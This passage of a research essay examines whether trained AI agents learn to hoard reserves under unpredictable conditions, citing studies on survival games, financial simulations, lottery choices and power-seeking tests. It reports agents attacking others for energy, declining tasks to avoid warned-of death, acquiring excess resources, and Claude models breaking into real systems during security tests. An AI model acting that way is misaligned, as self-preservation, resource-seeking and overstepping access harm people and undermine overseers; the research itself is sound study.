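- Training can make the agent face the same decision many times in one episode, with its wealth carried over, while leaving the reward alone.

All three improved results in the coin game. The last is surprising, because staking everything still gives the highest expected final wealth. But training learns from samples, and in long episodes the huge successes are too rare to show up in them. The same is true in the 60/40 environment. An agent that puts its whole stock on a each round has about a 1 in 165 chance of surviving ten rounds, so more than half of all batches of 100 episodes would contain no survivor. Over twenty rounds the chance is about 1 in 27,000. Gradient training could therefore teach caution in practice even where recklessness would score higher on the objective, calculated exactly.

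It is unclear how much of this applies to large AI systems. Researchers have tried the three remedies only in fairly simple environments, such as a simulated lunar lander, and Baumann and colleagues note that nobody has a good measure of how non-ergodic the usual test environments are. However, an agent that runs a business or manages its own computing budget would face rewards that compound, and developers might well train it for steady growth.

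Such training could produce an agent that keeps reserves, but we could not infer what the agent wanted from the reserves alone. In the coin game, a policy only has to output one number, the share to stake. A network that always outputs 0.25 keeps a reserve, but it may represent risk no more than a desert plant whose seeds germinate 45% of the time. The delivery robot could likewise learn to carry spare parts as a fixed habit, or because it predicts that it would lose deliveries without them. Both versions would earn the same reward, so training would not favor either.

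A model trained on an objective that produces no hedge could also have such wants. If it always chooses *a*, it might do so because it has learned that *a* usually works, or because it wants something that success would bring. The difference would matter only where the habit and the want led to different actions, for instance if someone offered the robot money or computing power it did not need for its deliveries.

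## How trained agents behave when their surroundings are unpredictable

A training objective can favour keeping reserves, gambling recklessly or neither, and calculation alone cannot show which of these a real AI agent has learned. No published study appears to have varied how unpredictable an agent's surroundings are and then measured what it keeps in reserve. The closest studies examine agents that run short of energy, manage money, choose between lotteries or have a chance to seize resources.

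### What a decisive test would look like

The test would make an agent's surroundings less predictable without changing what they yield on average. The experiment that compared great tits in steady and fluctuating temperatures used the same design.

Experimenters could require AI agents to spend 8 units of computing power a day to stay in operation. One group would receive exactly 10 units a day, and another would receive 5 or 15 with equal chances. Agents could spend any surplus on their task or store it. Those with a steady income would never need a store. On a variable income, a bad day would leave an agent 3 units short, so a store of 9 would cover three bad days in a row. If the second group stored more, unpredictability would be the cause. If it stored far more than any likely run of bad days required, insurance would not fully explain the behavior.

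Agents may also save for reasons unrelated to risk. To exclude these, *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) makes the standard economic assumption that βR < 1, where β is the weight an agent gives to consumption one period later and R is the return on savings. If β is 0.95 and R is 1.02, a unit saved is worth 0.97 units consumed today, so a rational agent saves only as a precaution.

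Uncertainty can make the best reserve larger or smaller. *AIM-Bench* (2025) puts language models in charge of stock while demand and delivery times vary at random. One of its tasks is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders goods before knowing the demand. Suppose the seller charges 10 per item, cannot keep leftovers, and is equally likely to face demand for 50 or 150 items. The best order is 150 if an item costs 2, but only 50 if it costs 8. With a steady demand of 100, the best order would be 100 in both cases. Experimenters should therefore compare an agent's reserve with the best reserve for its task, and treat only the excess as a possible preference for reserves.

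Many copies of one model can run at once, so the test also has to separate shared from independent risk. Let 100 copies receive the variable income. If a single coin toss decides each day's income for all of them, they are 300 units short between them on every bad day. If each copy has its own toss, their total income falls below the 800 units they need on fewer than one day in 50,000, so copies that can lend to one another need almost no reserve. Experimenters would have to forbid lending to find out whether a copy dislikes shared risk as such, which is the attitude that Robson thought selection could favour. The competing explanations would then predict different results:

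| Explanation | Reserve when income varies | Effect of sharing the risk | Effect of telling it as a human story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Rises to a definite size | None | None |
| Dislike of shared risk | Rises | Rises further | None |
| Imitation of human caution | May rise | Depends on the wording | Probably rises |
| General urge to accumulate | High even on a steady income | None | None |

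Copies can also create shared risk by making the same decisions. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), language-model agents request a limited resource, as people might decide whether to go to a bar that may be full. They read the same patterns into a few rounds of history, so they tend to make too many requests at the same time, even with different "personalities". But *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) shows that agents' orders can differ from run to run even with identical demand and stock. An experiment with one copy would miss both the excess requests and the variation between runs.

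*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) may have the closest existing design. Models play a game on a grid, and the researchers switch on one difficulty at a time, such as noisy sensors or surroundings that change during play. They report the models' performance and number of steps, which don't show whether the models kept reserves.

### Agents short of energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents based on eight language models on a grid with scattered energy sources. The setup was modeled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that compete for food. Agents used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce. The researchers gave them no goal, but told them that agents without energy die and that an agent can share energy or kill others to take theirs.

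When energy was plentiful, most agents based on GPT-4o-mini reproduced soon after they had enough energy to do so, but a substantial minority built up much larger stores first. They all had the same instructions, so this variation resembles diversified bet-hedging. But hardly any agents died, and there is no evidence that the variation protected the population. In another experiment, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while those based on GPT-4o kept exploring.

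An agent's statements about its energy reserves can be misleading. In one example from Masumori and Ikegami, an agent with 343 units of energy could see ten energy sources. It wrote that it was prioritising "systematic energy accumulation" but then stayed where it was, using energy and gaining none.

The best-known results come from trials in which two agents had 20 units each and there was no energy to collect. The table shows how often one agent attacked the other, both with the ordinary instructions and with an added sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game.

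| Model | Ordinary instructions | "Game" instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| The other five models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials with the ordinary instructions. All these percentages are multiples of a sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials. If the added sentence made no difference to GPT-4o, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

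In a further experiment, agents were instructed to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but complied in only a third of trials when the instructions included a warning that the route was poisonous and the agents would soon die. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

Masumori and Ikegami regard these results as evidence of a survival instinct. The results are weak evidence about reserves, because the experiments varied how scarce energy was and how deadly the route was, but not how predictable either was. An agent is not hedging when it avoids a death it was warned about in its instructions.

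### Agents in charge of money

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models run the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. The company starts with a cash reserve of $15 million and fails as soon as the cash runs out. Each month the agent can update the accounts, try to raise capital or do nothing. New capital takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waits for a crisis before raising it is usually too late.

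Only 16% of the models' runs lasted to the end. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, during an economic downturn that most models had entered with little more cash than they started with. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months. Two finance professionals who played the same game built up more than $150 million before the downturn and survived. The small model Qwen3.5-9B survived in 80% of its runs, with cash that peaked at about $100 million, while a model from the same family with more than forty times as many parameters survived in only 20%.

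These agents did not build up reserves by default, even though their instructions made survival the main objective and reserves would have helped them survive. The cause may have been poor planning rather than indifference, and newer models may plan better. The simulation includes both shared and independent risks, because every run meets the same downturn but has its own monthly fluctuations. Han and colleagues did not vary either risk, so we cannot tell from the results which one led Qwen3.5-9B to save.

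Agents in another simulation saved nearly all of a windfall. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated 100 language-model agents in a copy of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, where they worked, ran businesses and bought food. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of what a typical agent owned. After 311 simulated hours, they still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance. People typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall.

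Inertia explains this saving at least as well as hoarding does. Business owners changed only 0.3% of the prices on their menus, even when tourism rose twelvefold. Agents also kept inviting others to talk although more than nine in ten invitations failed, often with a message that they were already in too many conversations. Agents that rarely change what they are doing would leave their money where it was, whether or not they wanted security. Replacing the underlying model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured and lowered median wealth by 23%, so the saving may not be typical of language models.

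Regmi and colleagues compared different average numbers of tourists in the town, from one every two hours to six an hour. They could run the decisive test in the same town by alternating crowded and empty weeks while keeping the average the same, and seeing whether agents saved more.

### Choosing between lotteries

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured attitudes to risk directly. In their basic task, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or none. The researchers vary the sure amount to find where the model switches from the gamble to the sure tokens. On their scale, a switch at about 9.5 tokens means the model is risk-neutral, and a lower number means it gives up some expected value for certainty.

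GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models increasingly calculate expected values and choose the higher one. Older models came closer to neutrality when they were shown all the options together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. Claude Opus 5, an exception among recent models, was more cautious and more affected by changes in wording.

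Some models were more risk-averse when the stakes were larger. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the expected value for certainty when it was worth $10 million. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the smaller stake and about 15% at the larger one.

The part closest to power-seeking linked the tokens to extra GPU cores, the computing hardware that AI systems run on. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious when the cores were for themselves, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not change. A cautious model takes the sure amount and ends up with fewer cores on average, whereas a model that wanted as many cores as possible would be neutral about risk. The caution fits an agent that wants to be sure of having some cores.

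A model's attitude to risk may extend beyond lotteries. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models stayed similarly bold or cautious relative to the others across very different tasks, including steering a drone and allocating medical care. But preferring sure things is different from keeping a reserve. A risk-neutral agent may still do best with a reserve, as the delivery robot did, and a risk-averse agent has no use for one in a lottery it plays once.

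### Tests for instrumental goals

If reinforcement learning taught models that resources and survival are useful for almost any task, models should show more signs of seeking them as training goes on. He et al. (2025) introduced InstrumentalEval to test for this effect. It contains 76 written scenarios, and a second model judges whether each answer from the tested model shows reasoning that worries safety researchers, such as a plan to avoid shutdown or copy itself.

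*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) applied the test to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from preferred answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
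| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the final model scored lower than the model from before the two later stages. A larger model in the same family also ended lower, at 22%, compared with 36% after learning from examples. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding one correct answer does little to directly encourage a model to acquire resources or protect itself. That fits the arithmetic of single attempts, in which nothing carries over to the next task.

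The exact figures are uncertain. Each scenario accounts for 1.3 percentage points, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so if the final model reasoned for longer, some of its answers may have ended before it reached a plan. None of the test's six categories covers building up resources, so even a perfect measurement would not show whether training had taught the model to keep reserves.

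Tests that let models act cover this better. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) had leading models administer a simulated Linux computer and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including acquiring more resources than the task required. After correcting for errors by the automated judge, it estimated rates of 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The test detected every case when the instructions explicitly asked for power-seeking, so the low rates are probably not due to an insensitive test. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) also tests for resource acquisition and self-preservation, and varies conditions such as the stakes, the clarity of the instructions and how useful the behaviour would be. A reserve's usefulness depends partly on how unpredictable the surroundings are, so researchers could extend this design to hedging.

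A trained agent can behave harmfully without gathering reserves. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic found that the models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, but it found no evidence that they had goals beyond those tasks.

### Digital organisms that evolved under risk

*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013), later published as *Risk sensitivity as an evolutionary adaptation* (2015), simulates evolution on a similar problem. Each digital organism inherits a number, χ, and gambles once in its life, winning 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise nothing. The average payoff is 1 for every value of χ, so only the risk differs. Each organism's gamble is independent of the others'.

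Gillespie's formula for small populations predicts how much the risk matters:

| Chance of winning | Prize | Fitness in a population of 100 | Fitness in a population of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.9991 |

The simulations agreed with the general pattern. In populations of 100, the average χ after 950 generations was 0.69, compared with the 0.5 that Hintze and colleagues expected without selection. Populations of 5,000 or more showed little or no preference. Caution also evolved when 16,384 organisms lived in groups of 128, even if many moved between groups. It weakened when organisms gambled several times in their lives or when the gamble decided only a small part of their success.

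Other simulations give different results, so evolution under risk does not always favour caution. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* also compares safe and risky strategies with equal averages, and attributes the outcome to life history, how organisms reproduce, and population size. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, adding competing types to a finite population favoured risk-taking.

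Hintze and colleagues state that bet-hedging cannot explain their result because it requires repeated games. Their organisms also cannot keep reserves, since they gamble only once. The organisms evolved caution, but basic gradient training on expected reward would not systematically favor any gamble over another when all have an average payoff of 1. Running more or fewer copies of the model would not change that.

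### Caution learned from human writing

Language models may behave cautiously because they imitate people. Masumori and Ikegami favour this explanation, suggesting that human writing about food, money and danger reflects habits of survival, which a model picks up as it learns to predict that writing. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* likewise proposes that models' attitudes to risk come from human accounts of decisions and from human feedback in training.

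If this is right, evolved motives could reach AI systems through human writing, even if gradient training does not resemble evolution. This could happen even if a hedge belongs to the genotype rather than the individual, because the text records what individuals wanted and did. But the text would pass on learned caution along with evolved caution, including lessons from banks, wars and grandparents. Bet-hedging in plants, such as seed dormancy, would still contribute nothing by this route.

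Recent models, like people, became more cautious as the sums of money grew, and several were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves. One sentence about a game may have been enough to make GPT-4o much less aggressive. That is easier to explain if the model was continuing a familiar kind of story than if it had a stable preference for survival.

Simple imitation explains other findings less well. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick also learned from human text, yet stayed close to neutral at every sum from $10 to $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore think later training, rather than the text, may have made the leading models careful with large sums. The agents in Pokhara did not spend windfalls as people do, though they may have been imitating the advice people give about them.

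Training can also change what a model has learned from text. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains models on written descriptions of a character's attitude to risk, and finds that this shifts the models' measured attitudes far more than the comparison methods do. A developer could therefore make a model more or less cautious without changing how unpredictable its training tasks were.

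Experiments on agents that have never been trained on human text would separate imitation from the other explanations. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses small neural networks that have to find resources and avoid threats. In some conditions, the cues for both are hidden half of the time. If networks like these stored more when their supplies became less predictable but stayed the same on average, they could not have learned to do so from human writing.
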